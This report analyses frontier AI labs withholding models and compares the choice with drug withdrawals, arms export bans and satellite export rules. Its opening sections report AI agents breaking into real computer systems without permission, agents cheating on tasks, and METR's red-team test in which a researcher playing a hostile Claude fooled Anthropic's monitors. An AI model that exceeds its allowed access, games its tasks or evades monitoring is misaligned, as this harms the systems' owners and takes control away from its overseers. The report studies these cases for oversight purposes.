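On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission in three incidents during security tests. SiliconANGLE reported that an unreleased model was responsible for one of them. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. It therefore had more reason than OpenAI's agents to think its targets were not real.

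A fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found it only in August, while collecting records to share with METR. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed the relevant ones. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

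Anthropic might have taken even longer to find the January incident if it had not been preparing for an outside review. The incident was at least seven months old when Anthropic published its account on 9 September.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the company's own security failures and partly to the models, which had convinced themselves that their actions were acceptable and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The article also mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access.

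### What METR found inside four companies

METR had warned of this danger two months before the attack on Hugging Face, in a May 2026 study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to the models and to private information about how staff used them. METR ran six sets of benchmark tests and eight open-ended tasks, and examined real cases of misbehaviour, including some the companies had not made public.

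METR's *Progress Report* (2026) examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company tried hard to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

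METR had a fairly ordinary motive in mind. Agents often cheated or exceeded their instructions to finish a hard task, or to appear to have finished it. Wiblin cites one difficult programming task on which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something extreme to gain long-term power.

METR also placed a researcher, David Rein, inside Anthropic for three weeks to act as a hostile Claude. He disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught him almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes and planning. Current models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR thought it would be very difficult for them to do what he did.

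The models were also poor at planning an attack. Rein prepared 16 strategies that would work against Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that wouldn't, and Anthropic's best models could barely tell them apart. He estimated that Anthropic would catch a hostile Claude within days, or weeks at most.

The attack on Hugging Face fits these conclusions fairly well. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken in, but it could stop them once it found them. However, the agents had got back online after OpenAI rebuilt its system in early July. The rebuild was not the determined shutdown that METR had in mind, because OpenAI did not yet know what it was dealing with, but it shows that a routine clean-up may not be enough.

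The study had important limits. All four companies had agreed to take part, METR tested the monitoring from the inside at only one of them, and the models it studied are now out of date.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that it did so because of recent security incidents.

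Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked that estimate for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, Anthropic's internal models will become more dangerous as they become more capable, unless its safeguards improve too.

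METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

Anthropic has since given METR more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also gave up its veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis but kept the right to redact confidential information. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models for its study of how fast Anthropic's research was moving.

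### Too risky for the public, too risky for research?

Patel thinks a lab contradicts itself if it calls a model too dangerous for the public and then uses it to build a more powerful one. He compares such a lab to someone who thinks a pit bull is too dangerous for the park, so leaves it at home with the baby. If the lab's monitors can't catch the model helping a customer make a biological weapon, he argues, nobody should rely on them to catch agents corrupting the next model's training data.

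A lab's staff are few, vetted and monitored, while the public includes determined attackers who will keep trying until they get past the safeguards. This is a good reason to think a model is safer when only its maker uses it, provided the model does what its users ask. Such a model is dangerous when a terrorist uses it but may be safe when a researcher uses it to write training code. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for withholding Mythos Preview.

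The two kinds of monitoring also detect different things. A filter on a public model mostly checks for dangerous requests, whereas a monitor inside a lab has to detect when an agent goes beyond its task. A lab could be bad at filtering requests but good at monitoring agents, so Patel's claim that a lab must solve all the problems of public release before it can trust a model with research is too strong.

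Limiting a model to trustworthy staff does not make it safe if it takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. A researcher might, for example, leave such a model running as an agent overnight. Anthropic's own staff may account for about a third of all Claude usage, according to the leaked Aschenbrenner letter. If so, withholding Claude from every customer would prevent only about two-thirds of its use. The remaining third would include the work for which Claude has the most access to Anthropic's systems.

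Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that a misaligned model is more likely to cause a catastrophe when the company uses it internally than when customers use it.

Labs also monitor their staff's use less thoroughly than the reply assumes. OpenAI monitored most of its staff's use of coding agents but not the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and Rein got past Anthropic's monitors fairly easily.

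Patel is therefore right about models that a lab can't trust, but not about every model that is too dangerous to sell. A lab that fears misuse can make the public safer by keeping a model private. A lab that doubts the model's behaviour should first restrict its own use of the model, for example by giving it narrow tasks and little access to the lab's systems. The employees who spoke to Mills were mostly worried about how models behave, so keeping those models for research would not address their concern.

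### What the law requires

Kwon and Casper compared the main laws on internal deployment as they stood in January 2026.

| Law | What labs must do | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Send the state confidential summaries of the risks of internal use every quarter, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect certain whistleblowers | The state has no independent way to check the summaries |
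| New York's RAISE Act | Register with the state, send similar summaries every quarter, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | It has no whistleblower protection and no independent check |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Maintain a safety framework, reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, and report serious incidents throughout its life | A lab owes a detailed report on a model only when it puts the model on the market |

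Both state laws refer to models that a lab uses "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. The EU rules appear to cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use. But they exempt systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and a lab might argue that a model used only for AI research qualifies.

None of these laws requires a lab to get a regulator's approval before its staff use a model. Other dangerous industries face closer supervision. Kwon and Casper note that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit trial plans and results before they can sell a product.

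Faster reporting alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its role two days after its security alert, which would have met even New York's 72-hour deadline if the deadline ran from the alert. A regulator might argue that it ran from late May, when an OpenAI team saw the early signs, but the team did not recognise their importance and so would not have reported them.

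Two members of Congress responded to the attack by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require large developers to be able to throttle their AI systems. OpenAI could already stop its agents once it found them, so a rule requiring continuous monitoring would have been more useful. Other proposals would impose a waiting period before a lab could use a new model to build its successor.

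### What it costs to use a private model safely

A lab that keeps a model private can skip some of the filters it would need for customers. It still has to secure the weights, isolate its tests and monitor its agents, without revenue from the model to pay for this work.

OpenAI's response to the attack slowed its own work. It paused part of the training of its upcoming models, moved staff to security and safety work, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also locked away the prototype responsible for the attack, so researchers could no longer use it. Under its new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, so some false alarms will interrupt useful experiments.

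Outside evaluators cost much less. METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic's research, and equipment and desks for six people cost a company of that size very little. The greater drawback is the risk that trade secrets will leak, which Anthropic limits by redacting what METR publishes.

The computing cost of monitoring can be roughly estimated for Anthropic. Its compute bill was $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $3.3 billion a month. The Aschenbrenner letter estimated that Anthropic used about 15% of its compute in September to run Claude for its own staff, which comes to roughly $490 million a month. If monitoring added 10% to this, it would cost about $49 million a month, or less than 1% of revenue.

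Pausing research for safety could cost far more than monitoring, because Anthropic has to pay for most of its chips whether or not it uses them. If a pause left a tenth of them idle for six weeks, the company would waste about $450 million, enough to pay for nine months of monitoring.

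## What happened when drug companies withdrew or restricted products?

Drug companies sometimes have to stop selling a profitable product because it turns out to be dangerous, and the losses can be large. Merck and Pfizer each lost more than $20 billion of market value in a day, but Merck's shares fully recovered within three years.

### What a drug is worth to its maker

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company first tests the drug in the laboratory and then runs three phases of clinical trials on people. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) cites an estimate that developing a new drug costs $800 million to $1 billion.

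A patent stops other companies from selling copies of a drug. But companies apply for patents early in development, so they usually have only a few years of protected sales after approval. When protection ends, the drug's revenue typically drops by 80%, as Smith (2007) reports in *Merck's post-Vioxx comeback*.

Drug companies therefore depend heavily on a few products at a time. In 2004, Merck's cholesterol drug Zocor brought in $5.2 billion of the company's $22.9 billion in sales. Pfizer earned about $13 billion a year from its cholesterol drug, Lipitor.

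### Vioxx

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004. About 20 million Americans had taken it since 1999. A trial was testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. After 18 months of treatment, patients taking it began to have more heart attacks and strokes than patients on a placebo.

Merck thought it could have kept selling Vioxx with a new warning, according to a company statement quoted by PBS (2004). It withdrew the drug because patients had alternatives and the trial had raised serious questions. Vioxx never returned to the market, although FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 in February 2005 that the balance of risks and benefits supported selling it in the United States, according to Merck's *2004 Annual Report*.

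Vioxx had brought in $2.5 billion in 2003, about 11% of Merck's revenue and a larger share of its profit, according to the Taipei Times (2004). An analyst told CNN/Money (2004) that Merck had expected up to $3 billion from the drug in 2004. Merck's shares fell 27% on the day it withdrew Vioxx, which cut the company's value by about $26 billion. That loss was more than ten years of Vioxx sales at the 2003 rate, so investors were probably worried about lawsuits as well as lost revenue.

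The withdrawal itself was fairly cheap. Merck took a $726 million charge for returned pills, unsold stock and recall costs, and it also lost $700 million to $750 million in sales in the last three months of 2004. Its total sales for the year still rose 2%, helped by a 30% increase in sales of its asthma drug Singulair. Net income fell from $6.8 billion to $5.8 billion.

The legal costs were much larger, and Merck was still settling claims more than eleven years later.

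| Year | What Merck paid for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2007 | Money set aside to defend lawsuits | About $1.9bn |
| 2007 | Settlement with patients who had heart attacks or strokes | $4.85bn |
| 2011 | Criminal fine and civil settlement over how it promoted Vioxx | $950m |
| 2016 | Settlement with shareholders | $830m |

These amounts total about $8.5 billion, or more than three years of Vioxx sales, though insurers covered part of the last settlement. Analysts had initially projected about $30 billion on average, according to Smith. Merck fought the cases one at a time, and by the time it announced the main settlement, juries had found in its favour 12 times and against it five times, according to Merck (2007). That settlement cost the company about nine months of profit, according to California Healthline's *Merck Reaches $4.85B Vioxx Settlement To End Thousands of Lawsuits*.

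Nearly all of this bill came from the five years Merck had spent selling Vioxx. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion* describes allegations that Merck's representatives made misleading statements about the drug's heart risks to increase sales. Withdrawing Vioxx limited future claims by stopping new patients from taking it. If Merck had kept selling it after the trial, plaintiffs could also have argued that the company knew about the danger.

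By August 2007, Merck's shares were 12% above their level before the withdrawal. Smith attributes the recovery to cost cuts, Merck's legal strategy and two products launched in 2006 (the cervical cancer vaccine Gardasil and the diabetes drug Januvia). One analyst thought the two products would more than make up for lost sales of Vioxx and of Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax, which was about to lose patent protection.

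### Tysabri

Biogen Idec and Elan suspended sales of Tysabri, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, on 28 February 2005. The FDA had approved it three months earlier, based on one year of trial data. Two patients who took it with another drug had become seriously ill, and doctors linked Tysabri to PML, a rare and often fatal brain infection.

Biogen Idec and Elan shared Tysabri, but Elan depended on it much more. Biogen Idec's shares fell 42.6% in a day and Elan's fell 70.3%, according to BioWorld, a biotechnology news service. When a third case came to light, Biogen Idec's shares fell another 10% and Elan's another 53.6% (BioWorld 2005). Biogen Idec had two other best-selling drugs, and it made a $43 million profit in the quarter of the withdrawal even after a $36 million charge for Tysabri (FDAnews' *Biogen Idec Swings to $43 Million Profit* (2005)).

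In June 2006, the FDA agreed to bring back Tysabri, which many analysts had assumed was finished. Eric Schmidt of SG Cowen had told BioWorld that it was "clearly not going to be a big product". During the suspension, the companies checked 3,000 patients with the help of outside specialists and found no further cases of PML, according to The Pharma Letter's *Tysabri re-enters clinical trial program* (2006). Tysabri was also about twice as effective as existing drugs at preventing relapses. An FDA panel had voted unanimously for its return in March, as California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri* reported.

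After 15 months off the market, Tysabri returned with tight restrictions, which made its risk acceptable to regulators and patients but did not remove it. The FDA intended it for patients who had not done well on other treatments, and told doctors not to combine it with other drugs that affect the immune system (FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*). In the second quarter of 2008, Biogen Idec reported $147 million in Tysabri revenue, more than three times the figure a year earlier, and more than 31,800 patients were taking the drug. Then new brain infections appeared and shares in Biogen and Elan plunged again, according to RTTNews' *Biogen and Elan plunge after reporting brain infections in Tysabri users*.

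Elan's and Biogen Idec's shares had not recovered when the FDA approved the drug's return. At the end of that week, they stood at $15.97 and $46 respectively (BioCentury, *Ebb & Flow*, 2006), about 41% and 32% lower than before the suspension.

### Torcetrapib

Pfizer stopped developing torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, in December 2006, before the drug went on sale. About 7,500 patients in the final trial took torcetrapib with Lipitor, and another 7,500 took Lipitor alone. An independent board monitoring the results found that 82 patients had died in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the Lipitor-only group, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Pfizer withdraws heart drug* (2006). The board recommended ending the trial, and Pfizer did so the same day.

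Pfizer had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib. Its shares fell 10.6% on the next trading day after it pulled the drug (Agovino, 2006, *Pfizer stock hammered as drug yanked*). The company lost $21.3 billion in value, according to the NZ Herald, or about 27 times what it had spent on the drug. Investors had been counting on torcetrapib to replace Lipitor, which was due to lose its US patent in 2010.

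Pfizer had little choice, since the FDA would not have approved a drug that raised the death rate. But it found the danger before millions of people had bought the drug, so it avoided the kind of mass litigation that Merck faced.

| Company and drug | What the company stood to lose | First-day fall in shares | What happened to the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck, Vioxx | 11% of its revenue | 27% | Never returned |
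| Biogen Idec, Tysabri | A new drug with high expected sales | 43% | Returned after 15 months |
| Elan, Tysabri | Its most important drug | 70% | Returned after 15 months |
| Pfizer, torcetrapib | The planned successor to a $13bn-a-year drug | 11% | Abandoned |

### Selling a dangerous drug under control

The FDA allows companies to sell some dangerous drugs if they control how patients get them, under schemes it now calls Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS). About 75 drugs or groups of drugs had one in late 2014, according to the AAFP's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*. Nearly half of the schemes only provided information about risks, and the other 39 required doctors or clinics to take specific precautions.

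The precautions described in the FDA's *What's in a REMS?* vary from drug to drug. Under a strict scheme, a doctor must be trained and certified before prescribing the drug. The doctor explains the danger to the patient, who joins a registry and may have to sign an agreement. The patient then takes any required test, such as a pregnancy test. A certified pharmacy checks the doctor's certification, the patient's enrolment and the test result before dispensing the drug. The doctor may also have to monitor the patient during and after treatment.

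Tysabri's programme worked in much this way, and so did an earlier one for thalidomide. Doctors outside the United States began prescribing thalidomide as a sedative in the 1950s, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. About 10,000 children were born with severe defects. The drug did not reach the US market at the time, but it later proved useful against a painful complication of leprosy.

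Celgene wanted to sell thalidomide for this condition. Strickland reported for BioWorld that the FDA told Celgene the agency's decision would depend as much on the distribution controls as on the scientific evidence. Celgene designed a programme that required every doctor, pharmacist and patient to enrol, and required sexually active women who could become pregnant to use two methods of birth control (*Thalidomide use in the US*). The FDA approved the drug in July 1998. For the first three months, Celgene supplied only 500 doctors and 500 pharmacies, according to Pink Sheet's *Celgene Thalomid Initial Availability Will Be Limited to 500 Physicians*.

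Thalidomide became a commercial success despite these controls. It earned about $224 million in 2003, over $100 million more than in 2002 (BioWorld, 2004). About 90% of sales were for cancer-related conditions, for which the FDA had not yet approved the drug. Doctors could prescribe it for these conditions because the programme controlled the risk of birth defects and left them free to decide which illnesses to treat with it. By 2015, thalidomide and two related drugs were earning Celgene $6.97 billion a year, more than 75% of its revenue (BioSpace's *Celgene's Once-Nightmare Drug Turned Blockbuster Returns*).

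Celgene patented its safety programme. The patents held up other companies' plans for controlling a risky acne drug, and Celgene saw a chance to charge for licences, according to Pink Sheet's *Celgene In Licensing "Discussions" On Thalomid Risk Management Patents*. Safety controls can also protect a company from competition.

Anthropic's restricted access to Mythos resembles these programmes in that only vetted organisations could use the full model. But a REMS controls one known danger in people who have a medical reason to take the drug, whereas a lab has to judge its users' intentions. No test can reveal those the way a pregnancy test shows whether a woman can safely take thalidomide.

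### Shelving a drug to protect sales

Companies also withhold drugs that may be safe. In the early 2000s, the drug company Questcor had a US monopoly on a type of hormone treatment, which it sold as Acthar. In 2013 it bought the US rights to Synacthen, a potential competitor to Acthar, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, accused Questcor of buying Synacthen to protect its monopoly.

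A hypothetical example shows why this can be profitable. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year from a drug, and a start-up is developing a similar one that would earn $400 million a year and cut the company's profit to $500 million. If the company bought the start-up and sold both drugs, it might earn $1.05 billion a year. The extra $50 million may not justify years of expensive trials. But buying the start-up and shelving its drug would save the company from losing $500 million a year, so it can offer more than the $400 million a year the start-up hoped to earn.

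Cunningham and colleagues looked for this behaviour in records of 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. They followed each project before and after any takeover of its owner. They counted a project as overlapping with the buyer's products if both treated the same disease through the same biological mechanism. Companies rarely announce that they have dropped a drug, so the researchers checked each year for signs of continued work, such as a new trial or patent application.

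Overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to show signs of continued work after a takeover than projects bought by companies without a similar drug. Before the takeover, the two groups had progressed at about the same rate. The drop occurred mainly in markets with few competing drugs and when the buyer's patent had a long time left.

To estimate how many takeovers were meant to kill a project, the researchers compared the yearly chance of continued work for overlapping projects, 13.4%, with the 17.5% chance for other acquired projects. They assumed that a fraction *n* of the overlapping purchases were "killer acquisitions" with no chance of further work, and that the rest continued at the normal rate:

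13.4% = (n × 0) + (1 – n) × 17.5%

An estimated 23.4% of acquisitions of overlapping projects were killer acquisitions. Overlapping projects made up 22.7% of all acquired projects, so killer acquisitions were about 5.3% of all acquisitions. Comparing the overlapping projects with projects that nobody had acquired raises that estimate to 7.4%. The two estimates imply between 46 and 63 killer acquisitions a year.

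Innocent explanations for dropping the projects fit the evidence poorly. The result also held for start-ups with a single drug, so it does not seem to come from buyers keeping only a start-up's best drug. Nor does hiring the scientists seem to have been the main aim, since only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer. Killer acquisitions also tended to fall just below the price at which companies had to notify competition authorities. This evidence is persuasive, though the researchers could only infer the motive from patterns across many deals.

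A frontier lab has a similar motive, because a new model takes sales from the lab's older ones. The motive is weaker for a lab because customers can go to another lab if it delays the new model. The drug study suggests that shelving a product is profitable mainly when competition is weak, so a lab would be most tempted to do it if it got far ahead of its rivals.

### What made restraint bearable

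Patents protected drug companies from copies while their products were off the market. Nobody else could sell Tysabri during its suspension, so Biogen Idec and Elan could return to a market where their drug was still the most effective. However, the suspension used up some of the patent's life.

Having other products to sell mattered at least as much. Merck moved the sales staff who had promoted Vioxx to its remaining drugs, much as a lab can move chips from a withheld model to its older ones. Elan and Biogen Idec were affected by the same decision, but Elan suffered more because it had fewer other products to sell.

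Regulation also limited competitors' gains. When Merck withdrew Vioxx, shares in Pfizer, which sold a similar painkiller, Celebrex, rose 1.4%. Within five months, European regulators concluded that the whole class of painkillers increased heart risks and told doctors not to give any of them to patients with heart disease or a previous stroke. Rivals also needed approval to sell any new drug in the class, which limited how quickly they could take Merck's customers.

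Finally, the prospect of lawsuits made it expensive for a company to keep selling a drug after learning of a serious danger. Merck had also decided to go without insurance for certain product liabilities from 1 August 2004, two months before the withdrawal, so it would have to pay more of any such claims itself (Merck's *Contingencies and Environmental Liabilities*).

### Where the comparison with AI fails

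A lab has no patent that would stop a rival from building an equally capable model. Models also lose value far faster than drugs. Biogen Idec and Elan kept Tysabri off the market for 15 months, while GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for only about four months. A model withheld for as long as Tysabri would probably be obsolete by the time it went on sale. Cunningham and colleagues think their main findings apply beyond the drug industry, but they note that technology companies are harder to study because patents are weaker and keeping skilled staff is important.

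Merck had little use for Vioxx once it stopped selling the drug, but a lab can use a model it doesn't sell to write software and help build the model's successor. Withholding a model therefore costs the lab less. It also protects people less completely than taking a drug off the market, because a model in private use may still cause harm.

Drug companies also had clearer evidence than AI labs do. Pfizer's monitors could compare deaths in two groups of about 7,500 patients each, and Merck could compare Vioxx with a placebo. An AI lab cannot easily run a controlled trial to find out whether its model will help someone attack a power grid. Its executives may have to give up revenue because of a danger they can't measure, and investors may find that harder to accept.

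The threat of lawsuits is also likely to restrain labs less than it restrains drug companies. To claim money from Merck's settlement, patients had to show that they had suffered a heart attack or stroke, that they had received at least 30 Vioxx pills, and that they had received enough pills shortly beforehand to suggest they had taken the drug in the previous 14 days. Even then, lawyers struggled to prove that Vioxx had caused a particular patient's illness. If criminals used a model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients harmed would probably never have been the lab's customers and might not know which model the criminals had used.

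## What happened when governments restricted the sale of weapons and inventions?

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug, but it doesn't pay for the research or promise to buy the drug. A government that orders a new fighter aircraft usually pays for most of the development, buys most of the aircraft and decides who else may buy them. An arms maker can therefore lose most of the world market and still make money. Satellite companies and private inventors have faced similar restrictions without a government customer, so they had much less protection against lost sales.

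### A market with one buyer

The market for advanced weapons is close to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, because private customers can't legally buy a stealth fighter and the maker needs its government's permission to sell abroad. In the United States, the executive branch proposes arms sales and Congress reviews them case by case (Bolkcom and Chanlett-Avery, *Potential F-22 Raptor Export to Japan*, 2009).

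Suppose a fighter costs $10 billion to develop, and the government pays that cost plus a 10% fee. The company has earned $1 billion before it delivers any aircraft. If the government then forbids it to sell 50 aircraft abroad, at a profit of $15 million each, the company gives up $750 million but keeps the $1 billion fee. A lab that spent $10 billion of its own money on a model it couldn't sell would have to recover all of it some other way.

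Arms makers take some risk. *Air Force F-22 Fighter Program* (Gertler, 2013) describes how the US Air Force paid two teams of companies $691 million each in 1986 to build rival prototypes. Each team reportedly also spent more than $1 billion of its own money. Lockheed's team won in 1991, and the Air Force awarded Lockheed and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney development contracts worth $11 billion. The losing team had no other buyer for its design.

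### The F-22

The winning design became the F-22, a fighter that is hard to detect by radar and can cruise faster than sound. Congress did not want the technology to spread, so each year's defence spending law from fiscal 1998 on barred officials from using the money to approve an F-22 sale to any foreign government. Australia, Japan and Israel were interested in buying the aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Raptor Roulette*.

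Lockheed delivered the last of 195 F-22s, including test aircraft, in May 2012. The programme cost about $67.3 billion, of which $32.4 billion was for research and development. Gertler puts the cost at $369.5 million per aircraft, or $185.7 million for procurement alone. If the Air Force had bought the 750 aircraft it originally planned, the same development spending would have come to about $43 million per aircraft instead of roughly $180 million.

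By 2009, supporters of the F-22 saw exports as a way to keep the factory open. Japan wanted 40 to 50 new fighters and preferred the F-22. The Heritage Foundation's *Congress Should Support the Development of an Allied Variant of the F-22A* urged Congress to waive the export ban. Bolkcom and Chanlett-Avery agreed that Japanese orders could keep production going and reduce the cost of each aircraft, but noted that US taxpayers would benefit only if the Air Force also bought more. They also noted the risk of leaks, since Japanese military personnel had leaked secret data about a US weapon system in 2002.

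General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force's chief of staff, thought a sale of F-22s to Japan was unlikely, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *On F-22s for Japan*. Congress would have to change the law. Engineers would then have to make a version safe to export, at great expense, because nobody had designed the F-22 for foreign buyers. By the time they finished, the production line might have closed.

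Reopening the production line later would have been affordable. Estimates of the cost ranged from less than $200 million to the $900 million that Lockheed officials reportedly quoted to Japanese leaders. Spread over 50 aircraft, even the highest estimate would have added only $18 million to the price of each.

The export ban was probably not the main reason F-22 production ended. The Air Force had been buying about 20 F-22s a year, so 50 for Japan would have kept the line going for two and a half years. The US government cut more than 550 aircraft from its original plan. Having one guaranteed customer protected Lockheed from the ban, but also left it without another buyer when the government bought fewer aircraft.

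Lockheed still did fairly well. In December 2011, the month the last F-22 left the production line, Japan chose the F-35, which Lockheed also makes. Over about two years, the Air Force also gave Lockheed almost $1.4 billion in contracts to maintain the F-22 fleet, without inviting other bidders.

A lab can make an export version much faster than an aircraft company can. Anthropic took nine weeks to release a guarded version of Mythos, whereas Lockheed would have had to redesign parts of an aircraft.

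### Satellites

American satellite makers sold to commercial customers around the world, who could buy from European makers instead. In the mid-1990s, two Chinese rockets carrying American satellites failed. Hughes and Loral, which had built the satellites, allegedly helped China find out why, which raised fears that they had also helped its missile programme. Congress responded in 1998 with a law that reclassified commercial satellites as munitions. From March 1999, makers needed State Department export licences under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

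Early evidence suggested that export curbs hurt American satellite makers. Their share of the world market fell by 30 percentage points in 2000, to 45%, according to an industry study reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. Makers in California, where most of the industry was based, announced 13 orders for the most popular type of commercial satellite that year, down from 16 in 1998. European makers' orders rose from 6 to 16. The head of Intelsat, a satellite operator, said the company was willing to pay slightly more for a foreign supplier because it had trouble getting basic information from American ones.

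The State Department attributed part of the decline to stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites. The Californian and European totals together rose from 22 to 29, so a general slump in demand doesn't explain the change in orders.

A later government study, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), also blamed the rules. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, cites its finding that the American share of satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. He gives several reasons to doubt that export rules were the main cause:

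- The American share was already recovering by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while the strict rules were still in force.
- The government had treated satellites as arms for most of the period since 1976, so the years just before 1999 were an exception.
- The technology crash of 2000 and the recession of 2001 drove several American space companies into bankruptcy.
- Europe and China had their own reasons to build up their space industries, whatever the United States did.

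Hoffner also points out that the industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. Many of the sales in the 1996–98 figures therefore date from the early 1990s, when the strict rules also applied. But the same delay means that many satellites launched in 2002–05 were ordered between 1999 and 2002, just after Congress tightened the rules. The timing is consistent with the rules driving customers away at first, but can't prove that they did.

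The French company Alcatel tried to profit from the rules by offering an "ITAR-free" satellite, with no American parts that needed a State Department licence. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review. Hoffner notes that the first of these satellites launched only in 2005, so if the figures count launches, the gains came from something else. Investigators later found that Alcatel's most profitable "ITAR-free" model contained controlled American parts.

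Estimates of the lost sales vary widely. Companies told the Air Force Research Laboratory that licensing problems had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, or about $590 million a year. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, put the losses at $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, more than three times as much per year. Both figures come from people who wanted looser rules. Even Lauren Airey of the National Association of Manufacturers, which thought the rules had significantly hampered the industry, told Via Satellite (2011) that changes in technology and demand made the damage hard to measure.

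The government loosened the rules in November 2014 by returning control of most commercial satellite exports to the Commerce Department, but it kept the ban on sales to China. Hoffner thinks officials wanted to help companies sell more commercial satellites because the Pentagon was cutting its spending on space.

The restrictions probably reduced American makers' orders at first, but they did not ruin the industry. The makers could still sell at home, and some, such as Boeing, had large businesses outside satellites. An AI lab could lose foreign customers much faster, because its customers buy by the token and don't have to wait three years for a launch. They could also return faster, and some would have few local alternatives. An analyst discussing the Fable 5 export controls told Fortune that China had its own models but Europe had no real answer.

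### Inventions the government keeps secret

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government stop an inventor from publishing or patenting an idea. When a government agency decides that publication would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order (Federal Register, 2025). The office then withholds the patent even if the invention qualifies, and the inventor may not tell anyone about the invention. An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. The inventor must keep pursuing the application during that time, according to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*.

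The US government had 5,784 invention secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2017, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017). It issued 132 new orders that year and lifted 28, about one in 200 of those in force at the start of the year, so an inventor was unlikely to be able to wait out an order and then start selling. The number in force had reached 6,543 by fiscal 2025, according to the video *Your patent sucks*.

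Most secrecy orders cover inventions that the government helped to develop. As with the F-22, the government has often paid for the work and may be the main customer. But 39 of the new orders in 2017 were "John Doe" orders, which are imposed on private inventors whose work the government does not own. By 2025, the number of new John Doe orders had fallen to 18 a year.

Private inventors can claim compensation for the damage a secrecy order causes, but they have to show what they would have earned from an invention that no customer has seen. Nobody appears to publish a count of successful claims. Getting the order lifted may not help much either. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any invention released from secrecy in 2018 had since received a patent, the patent office had no record of one.

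These orders have little direct effect on frontier labs, because a lab that protects a model as a trade secret doesn't have to file the patent application that could lead to an order. But a lab would be in a position close to the private inventor's if the government barred it from selling a model and did not compensate it, although the inventor does not have $900 billion of compute commitments.

### A British secret

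Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removed this need. Anyone can use a person's public key to encrypt a message, but only that person has the private key that decrypts it. The method now protects much of the traffic on the internet.

Three mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in secret. Academics in the United States found the same ideas within a few years and published them.

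| Idea | Secret discovery | Open discovery | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general concept | James Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| The method now known as RSA | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Len Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| A way to agree on a key in public | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |

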